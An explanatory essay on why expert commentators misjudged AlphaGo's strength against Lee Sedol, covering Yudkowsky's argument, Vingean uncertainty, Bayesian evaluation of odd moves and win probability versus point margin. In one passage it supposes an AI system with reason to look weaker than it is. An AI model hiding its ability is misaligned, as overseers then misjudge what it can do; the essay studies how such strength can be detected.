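# Why observers cannot see a machine's strength in moves they do not understand, and how hidden ability in AI systems can be found

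## What did expert observers miss when AlphaGo played Lee Sedol?

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program developed by Google's DeepMind to play the board game Go, beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the strongest players of the modern era, by four games to one. Professional commentators following the games live often could not say who was ahead, even when the program's own calculations already favoured it. During the match Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on the risks of advanced AI, argued that AlphaGo's strength was real but that people had no way of seeing it (*Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, 2016). Strength here means how reliably a player or system reaches its goal against a given standard of opposition. His argument is relevant whenever the observer is weaker than the system being observed, which now happens with language models, the programs behind chatbots.

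### Go, and how AlphaGo played it

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid. A group of stones is removed when the opponent has filled every empty point next to it. The aim is to control more of the board, mostly by fencing off empty areas, which players call territory. Black has the advantage of moving first, so White receives compensation points at the end. In the Lee match White received 7.5, and the half point ruled out a tie. A win by half a point counts as much as a win by thirty. A player who sees no way to catch up normally resigns, so many games end without a final count. Professionals hold dan ranks from 1 to 9; Lee was a 9 dan with 18 world titles. When the players are unequal, the weaker one can take a handicap of extra stones. A one-stone handicap usually means only that the weaker player takes Black and the stronger player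 gives up the compensation, so it is worth roughly six or seven points.

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the version of AlphaGo that played in 2015. Its policy network assigned a probability to every legal move in a given position. DeepMind trained this network on 30 million positions from an online Go server until it predicted the human player's move 57% of the time. The team then improved a copy through games against earlier versions of itself, and used that copy to generate 30 million more positions, each from a separate game. They trained a value network on these positions to estimate who would win from any position. To choose a move, AlphaGo ran a tree search that simulated many continuations from the current position. The search favored moves that had scored well so far, and gave a bonus to moves that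 the policy network rated highly but the search had seldom tried. When it reached a new position, it averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a quick simulated game played to the end. AlphaGo then played the move that the simulations had visited most.

The first stage of training taught the policy network only to predict human moves. The later stages, self-play and training the value network, used only the result of each game, scored as +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If the chance of winning from a position is *p*, the position's value is *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1. A line of play that wins by a point and a half 99% of the time is therefore worth 0.98, and a line that wins by twenty points 80% of the time is worth 0.60. The margin, the number of points by which a player leads or wins, is not part of the calculation.

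AlphaGo gave a move and a win probability, its estimate of its chance of winning. The engineers could also look at its search, including the continuation it had examined most. None of this explained the move the way a teacher would explain it to a student.

Opaque moves are easily confused with unreadable networks. A move is opaque to an observer who cannot reconstruct the reasons for it, while a network is unreadable when nobody can trace, from its internal numbers, why it rates one position above another. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, was readable. Its scoring function was hand-built and, according to Quanta Magazine, combined more than 8,000 factors, down to a small deduction for a rook stuck behind its own pawn. An engineer could look up why Deep Blue preferred a position, even if the move baffled spectators.

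An unreadable network can also play moves that look human. Jon Diamond of the British Go Association went through AlphaGo's 2015 games without knowing which side was the machine, and wrote in the association's *AlphaGo Match against Fan Hui* that he found it hard to tell. An editorial in the journal *Nature*, quoted by Reason, worried that while an engineer can check a conventional computer's assumptions, with a deep network "the machine becomes an oracle". Yudkowsky's argument depends only on observers not understanding the moves, so it would apply equally to a human master who played brilliantly and refused to discuss the game.

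### The forecasts

AlphaGo's first professional opponent was Fan Hui, a 2 dan and the European champion for three years running. In a formal match on 5–9 October 2015, AlphaGo won all five games, the first by 2.5 points and the others by resignation. Fan and the referee, Toby Manning, had both expected Fan to win, as they recall in Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat*. Fan described AlphaGo as "very strong and stable", like a wall.

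After DeepMind announced AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui in late January 2016, stronger professionals went through the games and found faults. Myungwan Kim, a 9 dan, picked out move 31 of the second game, which would have been correct in some other positions but was a mistake in that one. In *Lee Sedol vs AlphaGo*, Anders Kierulf, a Go programmer and amateur 3 dan, drew the professional analyses together. He thought the program was very strong at reading, the skill of calculating many moves ahead, but that it sometimes copied standard patterns where the rest of the board called for something else, and seemed to undervalue the initiative. Fan had also won two unofficial games. Kierulf felt confident that the October version was weaker than Lee, and his bet for March was that Lee would lose a game or two but win the match.

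Most others who went on record also expected Lee to win. Lee predicted that he would win 5–0, or 4–1 at worst, according to Engadget's *Go's world champ expects Google AI to lose its big match*, though he said the program might beat him within a couple of years. The secretary general of the Korean Baduk Association (*baduk* is the Korean name for Go) expected the computer to win one or two games. Jonathan Schaeffer, whose program had solved draughts, compared AlphaGo to a child prodigy who lacked experience and thought Lee would win. Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time* reports that another programmer, Fotland, also expected the professional to win, but thought he would be shocked at how strong the program was.

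Hajin Lee, secretary general of the International Go Federation, was an exception, putting the odds at 50–50. She cited having heard more about the program and knowing how strong Lee Sedol was, and did not point to any particular move. Lee Sedol's confidence slipped for a similar reason. On the eve of the match, Korea JoongAng Daily's *Lee still sure of beating AlphaGo* reported that he no longer expected a clean sweep, because someone had explained the algorithm to him and he thought it might have acquired something like human intuition. In *8 years later*, Lee (2024) conceded that he had expected an easy victory and had underestimated the machine.

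This is only limited evidence that experts failed to see the strength in a strong player's moves, because the program changed before the match. The professionals studied games from October, and DeepMind spent the next five months improving both networks, the search and the hardware. Kierulf expected improvements and listed likely ones, but wrote that their effect was hard to guess. Somebody could have judged the October program perfectly and still have lost the bet in March. Since the October version never played Lee, nobody can say for certain that Kierulf was wrong about it.

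### What people saw in Seoul

The commentary during the match is a cleaner test, because the commentators were judging the games in front of them. But they were judging only who was ahead in a position, not how strong the program was overall.

The match ran from 9 to 15 March, with no handicap. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016) records that AlphaGo won the first three games and the fifth, and Lee won the fourth. *AI Computer Wins First Match against Master Go Champion* (Chouard, 2016) describes the first game from a seat near Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive. About three hours in, Hassabis passed his phone around a room of Google executives, who smiled at what they saw. The experts on the public broadcast were still unsure. Towards the end, Michael Redmond, an American 9 dan, called the game "very close", and Hassabis frowned and shook his head. Lee resigned three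 and a half hours after the start.

Hassabis's certainty came from DeepMind's technicians, who were watching AlphaGo's evaluation of the position, a number the public could not see. He was presumably not reading the board better than a 9 dan professional. Without that number, the executives would have understood the position no better than everyone else, and probably worse.

Lee said afterwards that AlphaGo had made some moves "that no human would ever make" (*Computer draws first blood in clash with Go grandmaster*, 2016). Move 80 of the same game shows how such moves unsettle the people who grade them. Younggil An, an 8 dan, had called it slack, but Kierulf, in *Four More Games*, wondered whether he could trust that verdict. Perhaps the program's evaluation already showed a win, and tidying up the area was the surest way to keep it. If so, the move looked slack only to someone judging it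 by points.

The usual example is Game 2, on 10 March. *AlphaGo Don't Care* (Kierulf, 2016) lists several places where AlphaGo broke with professional habit. At move 13 it played elsewhere when convention called for an extension at the bottom first. Move 15 was a probe of a kind that professionals normally save for much later. AlphaGo justified it only after another fourteen moves and the now famous shoulder hit at move 37, and ended up with about ten points of territory there. Late in the game, Lee threatened the top of the board and AlphaGo took points in the centre instead. According to *The Human Dethroning Continues* (Conn, 2016), many commentators suspected that the surprise moves were errors, but the moves later turned out to help.

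Reports of what Hassabis told the press that day differ slightly. In the American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016), he says that AlphaGo was confident of victory from the midway point, while the professional commentators could not tell which player was ahead. The British Go Association's *AlphaGo makes it two in a row!* (2016) adds that the program's estimate rose through the second half of the game, but DeepMind's own team "weren't that confident" because the commentators kept changing their minds. In Conn's report, Hassabis also says that the estimate is not always correct. So even the people who could see the estimate did not fully trust it, and the doubts of stronger Go players made them more cautious.

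Even the size of the final lead is uncertain. The British Go Association's report on the day put AlphaGo, playing Black, a few points ahead when Lee resigned. The association's later summary, *Google DeepMind Challenge Match*, calls the game very even all the way through but has Lee more than ten points behind at the end. Ten points is a lot between professionals, and is hard to reconcile with a very even game unless the commentators had lost track of the count.

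Lee may have seen more than the commentators did. He said at the press conference that at no point in Game 2 had he felt he was leading, and Motherboard also reported him saying that he never thought AlphaGo's moves unreasonable. If he felt that way during play, then the expert best placed to judge did read the direction of the game, and the commentators, who were analysing while talking to an audience, were the ones who missed it. We should discount his account somewhat, because Go professionals are customarily gracious about an opponent who has just beaten them, and knowing the result can easily distort a loser's memory of the game. Even if he never felt ahead, he may have thought the game was level, or only slightly worse for him, until late, so we can't tell from his remark whether he knew how far behind he was.

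### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky wrote his piece after Game 2 and posted it on Facebook while AlphaGo was winning Game 3. He suspected that the usual description of the games, in which Lee stood well and then the advantage somehow swung to the machine, was an artefact of how people read the board. Lee's chances may have been sinking slowly from early on, through moves that were slightly wrong in ways no human could detect. Laid out in steps, the argument runs like this:

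1. AlphaGo chooses moves to raise its probability of winning and gives no weight to the margin, so a certain win by half a point is as good as any other win.
2. People judge a lead largely by visible territory. Against a player of Lee's class, the moves that do most for the probability of winning often do little for visible territory.
3. Professionals do not understand what many of AlphaGo's moves are for, in some cases even after they have seen them played.
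4. So a board that looks level to a professional may be one that AlphaGo is close to certain of winning, and a run of level-looking games does not show that the program is only slightly stronger than its opponent.

For example, he wrote that, for all anyone could tell from the games so far, AlphaGo might win even if Lee had a one-stone head start.

The first and third steps block different ways observers could have seen AlphaGo's advantage. If AlphaGo had played to win by as much as possible, a large advantage would eventually have turned into points that anybody could count, however strange the moves looked. If professionals had understood the moves, they could have recognized a quiet one as a safe way to close out a won game, and the small margin would not have misled them. Yudkowsky's argument works only if both ways are blocked, or nearly so.

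The "for all we know" in the handicap remark means only that the games did not rule out AlphaGo being able to give Lee a stone. Neither the remark nor the four steps give a positive reason to think it could have, since a program barely better than Lee would also have produced boards that looked level. Yudkowsky also made a stronger claim, that Lee was probably "far outclassed". This was supported by the results, since AlphaGo had won two games and was on its way to winning a third, and by his view that a machine that had improved so fast was unlikely to stop just at Lee's level. The look of the games added no support. He also argued that people could not reliably spot AlphaGo's errors, which is a separate claim with its own problems.

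He did not think AlphaGo was hiding anything. As far as he could tell, it had no model of human players and played as though its opponent were another copy of itself, so its "underplayed strength", as he called it, was a by-product of the rules of Go and of how people lose to better players. He was more worried about a system that did have a reason to look weaker than it was. To an observer, the two could look much the same until the end.

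Yudkowsky expected that within a few years several Go programs would be clearly stronger than any human, and that their analysis would show whether Lee had really been losing while the board looked even. Then AlphaGo lost Game 4, with some strange play, and he revised his piece before the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, republished it on 15 March. A note at the top says the piece is "at least partially invalidated" and should be taken with a grain of salt. He still thought AlphaGo was well above Lee, but "superhuman with bugs", meaning that some of its moves only looked stupid and a few really were. He exempted chess, where programs had long since outgrown such bugs. He also now allowed that the near-even games might be a quirk of Monte Carlo search, the method of averaging over many simulated continuations, instead of a sign of play too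 good for people to follow. If his original reading was right, a stronger program analysing the March games should find that Lee's winning chances fell early, while professionals still called the board even. If the closeness was a quirk of the search, it should find that AlphaGo gave up real advantages.

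## Why can a weaker player not read strength off the moves?

Yudkowsky's claim that professionals did not understand AlphaGo's moves draws on an idea about chess that he set out before AlphaGo existed. In *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, he asks what he can mean by calling Garry Kasparov a better player than a lesser grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky plays too weakly to tell the two apart by their play. If someone shows him a position and asks what either man will do, he can only look for the best move he can find himself. He therefore makes the same prediction for both men in every position, and he cannot tell from any single move which of them he is watching.

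His belief that Kasparov is the better player changes only his predictions about how the game ends. He gives more probability to final positions that are wins for Kasparov, and a run of draws and losses would count against his belief. He compares this with a friend driving him to the airport through a city he does not know. He cannot predict whether the friend will turn left or right at any junction, but he is confident that they will arrive, because the friend knows the roads and wants him to catch the flight. He therefore learns nothing about Kasparov's strength from judging individual moves, but a good deal from results.

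### Same moves, different ending

*Vingean uncertainty*, an article on Arbital, an AI alignment reference site much of which Yudkowsky wrote, gives a stricter version. Someone plays against Deep Blue and, before each of its moves, writes down a probability for every legal move. A person with no idea what Deep Blue will do can give each of 20 legal moves 5%. RandomBlue is an imaginary replacement for Deep Blue that picks each move at random according to those probabilities, so a move the person thought 30% likely from Deep Blue comes up 30% of the time. At every turn the person gives both players' possible moves the same probabilities, yet expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

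By Bayes' rule, each move multiplies an observer's odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the move's probabilities under them. For Deep Blue and RandomBlue, that ratio is always 1, because RandomBlue chooses its moves using the observer's own probabilities for Deep Blue's moves. An observer who considered only how expected each move was would finish the game with the same odds as at the start.

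A reasoner with unlimited computing power could not hold these beliefs together, because multiplying the move probabilities through to the end of the game would give it the same chance of winning against both players. People can't do that calculation, so they can assign the same move probabilities to both players and still expect different results.

The difference in strength between Deep Blue and RandomBlue comes from facts about the position that the observer cannot work out. Suppose that at each turn the observer gives a total probability of 2% to moves that lose the game, without knowing which ones lose. Deep Blue calculates that they lose and avoids them. RandomBlue, which draws its moves from the observer's probabilities, has about a 55% chance of playing at least one of them over forty turns.

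The thought experiment exaggerates a little, because in a real game some of a move's effects are visible before the game ends. In chess, a beginner who can't tell that a move is a mistake can see three moves later that it lost a queen. This happens less often in Go, where a player can fall behind without losing a single stone.

### What Vinge's principle rules out

The idea that a weaker mind cannot foresee a stronger one's choices is named after Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who once tried to write a story about a superhumanly intelligent character. His editor rejected it, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* makes the general claim that in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep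 Blue at chess by making the same moves. So its engineers had to give up knowing its moves in advance, although they still knew that it would try to win.

A reader commenting on the article objected that a person could predict every move by working through Deep Blue's program with pen and paper. The principle allows for this by excluding machine aid, and the reader conceded that the calculation would take too long to be feasible. It would also not help much with understanding, because the person would have the right move without knowing why it was right.

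The argument shows only that an amateur cannot always predict a champion's next move. The amateur can often guess it, for instance when there is only one sensible way to recapture a piece. Nor does the argument show that unpredictable play is strong. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* uses a broader term for agents whose strategies people cannot foresee, and points out that a program might be uncontainable merely because it searches in places where people seldom look, even if it is less competent than they are. According to Arbital, most anecdotes about AI systems doing surprising things fit this description. Yampolskiy's *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), which treats unpredictability as a formal limit on what people can know about smarter systems, opens with Yudkowsky's remark that intelligence is not unpredictable in the way a random number generator is. That is true, but an observer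 who sees only one surprising move may be unable to tell whether it came from intelligence or randomness.

Yudkowsky's argument about AlphaGo needs a stronger condition than Vinge's principle. The commentators must have failed both to predict the moves and to see their point afterwards. Arbital calls this condition strong cognitive uncontainability and gives the example of cooling a house in the 11th century. The owner would understand a plan to bring in water from a nearby river, even without having thought of it. But the owner could not tell from a sketch of an air conditioner why it would work, because that requires facts nobody knew at the time.

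Go has no hidden facts of this sort, because everything that makes a move good follows from the public rules. When professionals don't understand a move, it is because they can't calculate far enough or can't judge the positions at the end of the calculation. So we would expect a good Go move to be less baffling than the air conditioner, and sometimes to make sense as soon as it is played. In tic-tac-toe, no move baffles people who know the basic strategies, because they already play perfectly.

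### How an observer can be misled

An observer who cannot interpret a move learns nothing from it. An observer who interprets it wrongly is worse off.

Suppose someone starts out thinking it 50% likely that a machine is strong. They believe that strong players make a certain odd-looking move 5% of the time when the chance comes up, and that weak players make it 10% of the time. There is nothing foolish in having such beliefs. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), which introduced a chess program called Maia that imitates human players, starts from the fact that players at different skill levels choose different moves. If the machine makes the odd move twice, the observer multiplies:

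- strong: 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.00125
- weak: 0.5 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.005

The probability that the machine is strong is now 0.00125 / 0.00625, or 20%. The arithmetic is right, but if the observer has the rates backwards, and strong players make the move 10% of the time and weak ones 5%, the same two moves should have raised the estimate to 80%. Watching longer makes the error worse, because the observer misreads the move the same way each time. After five such moves the observer would be 97% sure that the machine is weak.

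An observer can use game results to correct the mistake without understanding the moves. Suppose a strong machine would win 91% of its games against a given opponent, and a machine equal to that opponent would win 50%. The strong machine wins four in a row with probability 0.91⁴, about 0.69, and the equal one with probability 0.5⁴, about 0.06. An observer who saw only the four wins would go from 50% to about 92% confidence that the machine is strong. One whose confidence had dropped to 20% because of the odd moves would rise to about 73%.

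An observer who already trusts the machine reads an odd move differently. Arbital gives the example of Deep Blue, which plays whichever move it rates as most likely to win. If it plays a move that the observer thought poor, it must have rated that move above every other, including the observer's favourite. Either the favourite was worse than it looked or the odd move was better, and since the odd move beat every alternative, the observer mostly concludes that it was better. The observer now expects to do worse in the game. If RandomBlue makes the same move, it has picked a bad move by chance, and the observer expects to win sooner. The trusting observer assumes that Deep Blue is efficient relative to them, meaning that it makes no error they could predict or improve on.

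The same calculation gives both readings if the observer is unsure whether the move is a good or bad sign. Suppose two people each think it 80% likely that the odd move is a bad sign, with the 5% and 10% frequencies above, and 20% likely that it is a good sign, with the frequencies swapped. One starts neutral about the machine, and the other is already 99% sure that it is strong.

| | Machine is strong | Odd move is a good sign |
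|---|---|---|
| Neutral observer, at the start | 50% | 20% |
| after two odd moves | 32% | 20% |
| after four wins as well | 84% | 43% |
| Trusting observer, at the start | 99% | 20% |
| after two odd moves | 98% | 49% |
| after four wins as well | 99.8% | 50% |

The neutral observer lowers their opinion of the machine and learns nothing about the move, while the trusting observer barely changes their opinion of the machine and more than doubles their estimate of the move. The neutral observer begins to suspect that the move was good only when the machine's wins come in. The trusting observer is better off if the machine deserves the trust, but otherwise will mistake every blunder for a deep idea.

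### Finding a move and recognizing one

People can often see that a move is good once somebody else has played it, just as it is easier to check a solution than to find one. The theory so far leaves this out, because it treats the observer's judgment of a move as fixed. The clearest example of such a move from the Lee match is AlphaGo's move 40 in Game 5, a jump towards the centre. Fan Hui, the European champion whom AlphaGo had beaten in October 2015, discusses it in *Renewal*, a commentary on the game with analysis by the professionals Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang. The move had "surpassed our imagination", he wrote, yet the experts all agreed that it was right once they had seen it. He explained that White's groups on the left and right were each short of room to grow, and that the jump loosely linked them, held back Black at the top and began to enclose the centre. Any strong player can follow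 this explanation, although none of the experts had thought of the move.

This is evidence against a strict reading of Yudkowsky's third step, because the move was unexpected but understandable. The evidence would be stronger if the experts had recorded their verdict before they knew the result. Fan wrote after AlphaGo had won the game and the match, so his readers and colleagues had good reason to look for merit in any move it made, like the trusting observer in the table.

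Eighteen moves later, at moves 58 and 59, AlphaGo made an exchange that let one of its own groups die, although many of the live commentators had already found a line that was bad for Lee. Fan wondered if this was another blunder like the one in Game 4, then saw in the program's data that its win probability had hardly moved. He still called the choice foolish by the human standard of looking for the best move, and thought AlphaGo might have missed a chance to finish the game there, but it was not behind. By move 68 AlphaGo's estimated chance of winning was above 70%, while Lee seemed to Fan just as pleased with his own position. In this case strong players could see the exchange but needed the program's estimate to know how much it had hurt AlphaGo's position.

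Zaidi and Guerzhoy (2024), in *Predicting User Perception of Move Brilliance in Chess*, studied recognition on a larger scale, using 8,574 games annotated by users of the chess site Lichess. The annotations marked 820 moves with two exclamation points, the usual sign for a brilliant move. They ran two programs on each position: Leela Chess Zero, which is far stronger than any human, and Maia, set to play like a decent club player rated about 1900. Maia is a sensible stand-in for a weaker human because it learned from human games. A weakened ordinary engine would have been a worse one because it makes different errors from a person, as *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* (2026) notes.

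A neural network learned to tell brilliant moves from others by the shape of the two programs' searches, with 79% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. A simpler model given only the programs' estimates of the winning chances reached 61%, so the quality of a move did not explain much by itself. Zaidi and Guerzhoy then set Maia's evaluation of each move to the lowest possible value and changed nothing else. The network's brilliance score, which runs from 0 to 1, rose by 0.026 on average. Other things being equal, then, a move looks more brilliant when a weaker player would have thought little of it.

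This supports the idea that people can admire moves that players of modest strength would have missed, but the effect is small and concerns the network's predictions, not the users directly. The users were also anonymous, and Lichess lets annotators consult a strong engine, so some probably knew a move was good before they found it beautiful. Zaidi and Guerzhoy did not compare how players of different strengths rated the same moves, which would be the most relevant experiment for the commentators in Seoul.

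### The judge's ceiling

The closest study to that experiment comes from outside games. David Dunning, a psychologist known for work on why unskilled people overrate themselves, described it in SmartPlanet's *Why 40% of us think we're in the top 5%*. His team tested people's logical reasoning, then showed them other students' answer sheets and asked how many of the 20 answers were right. Judges easily spotted poor performers, such as someone with four correct answers, but estimated that a perfect sheet had only 12 or 13. Offering up to $50 for accurate estimates did not help. Dunning thinks judges mark a correct answer wrong when it differs from their own. *On Identifying Human Capital* (Dunning, 2015), a review of such studies, calls this the problem of the "flawed evaluator".

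A simple model shows what kind of blindness this is. Suppose a judge would choose correctly in a share *a* of cases and scores other people by how often they agree with the judge's own choice. In the cases the judge gets right, a player agrees with probability *s*. In the rest, the player happens to make the same mistake as the judge with probability *c*. The player's score is then

*a* × *s* + (1 − *a*) × *c*.

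A perfect player agrees with all of the judge's correct choices (*s* = 1) and shares none of its mistakes (*c* = 0), so it scores exactly *a*, the judge's own level. A judge who can answer 12 of 20 questions will give a perfect answer sheet 12, about what Dunning reports. With *a* at 0.6, a weak player who agrees with half of the judge's correct choices and shares a fifth of its mistakes scores 0.38, and a strong player with *s* at 0.9 and *c* at 0.05 scores 0.56. The scores rank these players correctly, but the strong player is only 0.04 below the perfect one, and a copy of the judge, mistakes included, would score highest. Telling the strong player from the perfect one would take roughly 1,200 moves from each. AlphaGo made 140 moves in Game 5, the longest game of the match.

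In *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess*, Guid and Bratko conclude that a judge need not be stronger than the players to rank them sensibly. They had the chess program Crafty, rated about 2620, grade the moves of fourteen world champions from their title matches between 1886 and 2006. A champion's score was the average difference between Crafty's evaluations of the move played and the move it preferred. Readers objected that Crafty was weaker than the champions, so Guid and Bratko repeated the work with stronger programs, and with Crafty looking only a few moves ahead. José Raúl Capablanca came out best, ahead of Max Euwe, who was ahead of Wilhelm Steinitz, at every search depth and with every program. *Chess Performance Benchmarking*, another paper on this kind of measurement, calls Crafty's success counterintuitive and in need of justification.

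The formula partly explains how a mediocre judge can rank stronger players. Over thousands of positions, the judge is right often enough that better players agree with it more often, and its mistakes affect all the players' scores about equally. When they don't, the ranking becomes unreliable. Bobby Fischer scored much better when judged by the strongest program, Rybka 3, than by Crafty, and the two programs ranked Kasparov and Anatoly Karpov in opposite orders. Capablanca's score was also helped by his preference for simple positions, where mistakes are easier to avoid. Even when programs agree, the ranking could be wrong, since they could all share a bias.

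This is all consistent with Yudkowsky on the point that matters most for AlphaGo. Guid and Bratko's measure gives the best possible score, zero, to a player who always chooses the move the judge rates highest. A machine that departs from the judge because it sees further gets a worse score each time, so the method can rank players below the judge's level, and to some extent above it, but cannot show how far above it a player is. The professionals commenting live made much rougher judgements, from far fewer moves. The problem goes away when the judge is stronger than the players, and *Accelerating Skill Assessment in Chess* (2026) describes a line of work that estimates people's ratings from the quality of their moves, as judged by modern engines.

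### Is there one line of skill?

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* (November 2025), a story that extends the point from chess to superhuman AI. Mr. Humman, a club player in a small town, believes that he belongs to the "top tier" of chess, where players have different strengths and none is simply better. He gives himself a 40% chance against Mr. Assi, a visiting International Master, and loses. Assi was playing two other games at the same time and passed up many chances to win sooner, so that the game would last long enough to be instructive. Humman blames bad luck. The only advantage he can see in Assi is speed, which is visible on the surface. He cannot imagine that Assi's moves are better, because he did not notice any ideas in them that were new to him.

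Humman may be less of a caricature than several readers thought. The Association for Psychological Science's *Is Overconfidence Avoidable?* cites two 2025 studies by Heck and colleagues in which tournament chess players remained overconfident despite years of precise public feedback on their results.

Tessa, the young woman who argues with Humman, grants that a player's head contains no single number for strength. But she says that if one player usually beats a second, and the second usually beats a third, the first will probably beat the third. This did not have to be true, but it is, and that is why Elo ratings, which are computed from results, predict the score between two players. She pictures what underlies the ratings as many small arrows, one for each position, showing which player's likely move is better, with about nine in ten pointing the same way.

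A serious version of Humman's objection starts from games like rock-paper-scissors, where every choice beats one rival and loses to another, so nobody can rank the three. Game theorists call such a relation non-transitive. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that games such as Go and chess contain both a ranking by strength and cycles of this kind, arranged in the shape of a spinning top. Height stands for general strength, and width for the number of cycles among players of about that strength. The shape is widest in the middle and narrows towards the upper tip, because there are many ways to be a middling player and few ways to be an excellent one. It also narrows at the bottom, among players who are trying to lose.

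Czarnecki and colleagues proved that Go contains cycles of at least 2^1000 strategies, in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. In their proof, two players use their early stones as a code to announce who they are, then look up in a prearranged table which of them is to win, and play accordingly. Each side has room for about 1,000 binary digits of code. As they say, people are unlikely to play like this, so the proof shows that Go strategies can't all be ranked from weakest to strongest, but we learn very little from it about players who want to win. They also simulated about 1,000 computer players in each of several real-world games, and in every game found the most cycling among players of middling strength, though their Go board was only three points by three. *JiangJun* (2023) found a similar pattern in more than 10,000 human games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

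If the picture holds, Humman is right that differences of style matter but wrong about where. They matter most among middling players and decide games between people of similar strength, but they do not let a club player beat an International Master. The objection weakens Tessa's small arrows more than her case for ratings, because the arrows assume that one move is better than another no matter who is playing.

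*as if chess moves could ever have an objective quality* (2025), a reply to the story on the blog apriiori, disputes this assumption. Strong players choose openings that an engine rates as much as 0.3 of a pawn worse if they expect the opponent to be unprepared, and in fast games they may sacrifice half a pawn or more to reach a position they will handle better. In principle every position is a win, a draw or a loss with perfect play, but a won position may need a long, difficult sequence that the player would get wrong, so the theoretically losing move is the better choice. Engines also disagree in their evaluations. Guid and Bratko show a position from a 1914 game between Emanuel Lasker and Capablanca that ten programs, all searching to the same depth, evaluated at between 0.20 and −0.35 of a pawn, so they disagreed about which side was ahead.

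The blog post grants that ratings and engine evaluations work most of the time. But to judge an odd move, a weaker observer now has to know something about the opponent as well as the position, which makes moves even harder to use as evidence. Results can mislead for a related reason. The post points out that someone could in principle memorize a sequence of moves that beats a particular engine, provided the engine always replies in the same way. That person would win every game against it, and an observer doing the calculation with 91% and 50% would soon be sure the person was strong, even though they would not show that strength against anyone else.

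## Was AlphaGo really ahead when the board looked even?

Yudkowsky suspected that AlphaGo could be almost certain to win while the board looked even, because it tried to maximize its chance of winning regardless of the margin. Basic probability theory shows how this could happen. We can check whether it happened in Seoul by looking at AlphaGo's own estimates, some of which DeepMind later published, and at stronger programs' evaluations of the same games.

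### Points and probability

In the middle of a game nobody knows the final margin. Suppose it follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The centre of the curve is the lead a player can expect, and the standard deviation, or spread, measures how far the result is likely to stray from it. The player wins if the margin comes out above zero, so

win probability = Φ(lead ÷ spread),

where Φ(*z*) is the proportion of a normal distribution that lies less than *z* standard deviations above its centre.

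Suppose a program must choose between two moves. After the first, its expected margin is 12 points with a spread of 8, perhaps because a large fight is unsettled. After the second, its expected margin is 3 points with a spread of 1. The first move wins with probability Φ(1.5), or about 93%, and the second with probability Φ(3), or about 99.9%. AlphaGo would choose the second, which loses about one game in 740 instead of one in 15. A person counting points would prefer to be 12 ahead, and would think the program had given up nine points.

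A lead can also become decisive without growing:

| Expected lead | Spread | Win probability |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 8 | 65% |
| 3 points | 4 | 77% |
| 3 points | 2 | 93% |
| 3 points | 1 | 99.9% |
| 12 points | 8 | 93% |

As the fights end and the borders close, the range of likely final scores narrows. A player who leads by 3 points throughout the game therefore goes from a slight favourite to a near-certain winner, but a spectator who only counts points always sees a close game. Counting points leaves out that range, which is much harder to judge by eye.

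Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, built a Go program around nearly the same formula. AlphaGo's value network outputs a single number for each position, and theirs outputs two, *α* and *β*. The win probability is then

1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(*α* + *k*))),

where *α* is the expected difference in points on the board, *k* is the compensation (positive for White and negative for Black), and *β* is how certain the program is of the difference. So *α* + *k* is the lead, and *β* does the job of one over the spread. They used a slightly different bell-shaped curve, but the lesson is the same: one win probability can stand for a big uncertain lead or a small safe one.

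### Game 5 in AlphaGo's figures

Fan's commentary on Game 5 is one of a set on the match that DeepMind published in September 2016. The commentaries include the assessments AlphaGo made during play, as *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries* (Garlock, 2016) notes, and there are enough of these to follow Game 5 from AlphaGo's side. AlphaGo had White because Lee had asked for Black. The third column applies the formula backwards to show how large a lead, in spreads, each estimate implies.

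| After move | AlphaGo's win probability | Lead ÷ spread | Fan's account of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 56% | 0.15 | Black seems to have a lot of territory |
| 68 | above 70% | above 0.52 | White has profited at the bottom, and Lee is pleased with the left |
| 80 | 76% | 0.71 | Lee has retreated, and the centre is turning White |
| 90 | 84% | 0.99 | Lee's attempt to reduce the centre has backfired |
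| 106 | 86% | 1.08 | White has protected a corner |
| 144 | 92% | 1.41 | The gap in points is small |

The 56% at move 26 is weak evidence by itself. AlphaGo's data showed a preference for White, so its estimate may have been above 50% before the first move. Nie Weiping, a senior Chinese professional, later came to the same view of the opening as AlphaGo. He imagined taking four stones of each colour off the board, which left the balance about the same, and saw that Black's remaining stones were too cramped.

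The exchange at moves 58 and 59 let a white group on the left die, which looked like a plain loss to spectators, but dead stones in Go usually stay on the board until the end and can still help in a nearby fight. AlphaGo's next move, 60, started an attack at the bottom that would have failed earlier. Black's best reply no longer worked because White could now threaten, at the critical moment, to bring the dead stones back to life. Lee had to prevent that, so White made a large profit at the bottom and shut Black into the corner. Fan suggests that this profit may have been AlphaGo's compensation for the lost group.

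AlphaGo's win probability barely moved, but the exchange could still have been a mistake. A move is a mistake if a better one was available. If AlphaGo had overlooked the stronger continuation that live commentators had found, its estimate before move 58 would not have included it, so the estimate would not have dropped when AlphaGo played something else. The steady estimate shows that AlphaGo did not judge itself to have fallen behind. To show that it had missed nothing, we would need a stronger program. *Part 10* (2016), a blogger's review of the game, attributed the whole episode to ignorance of a common tactic.

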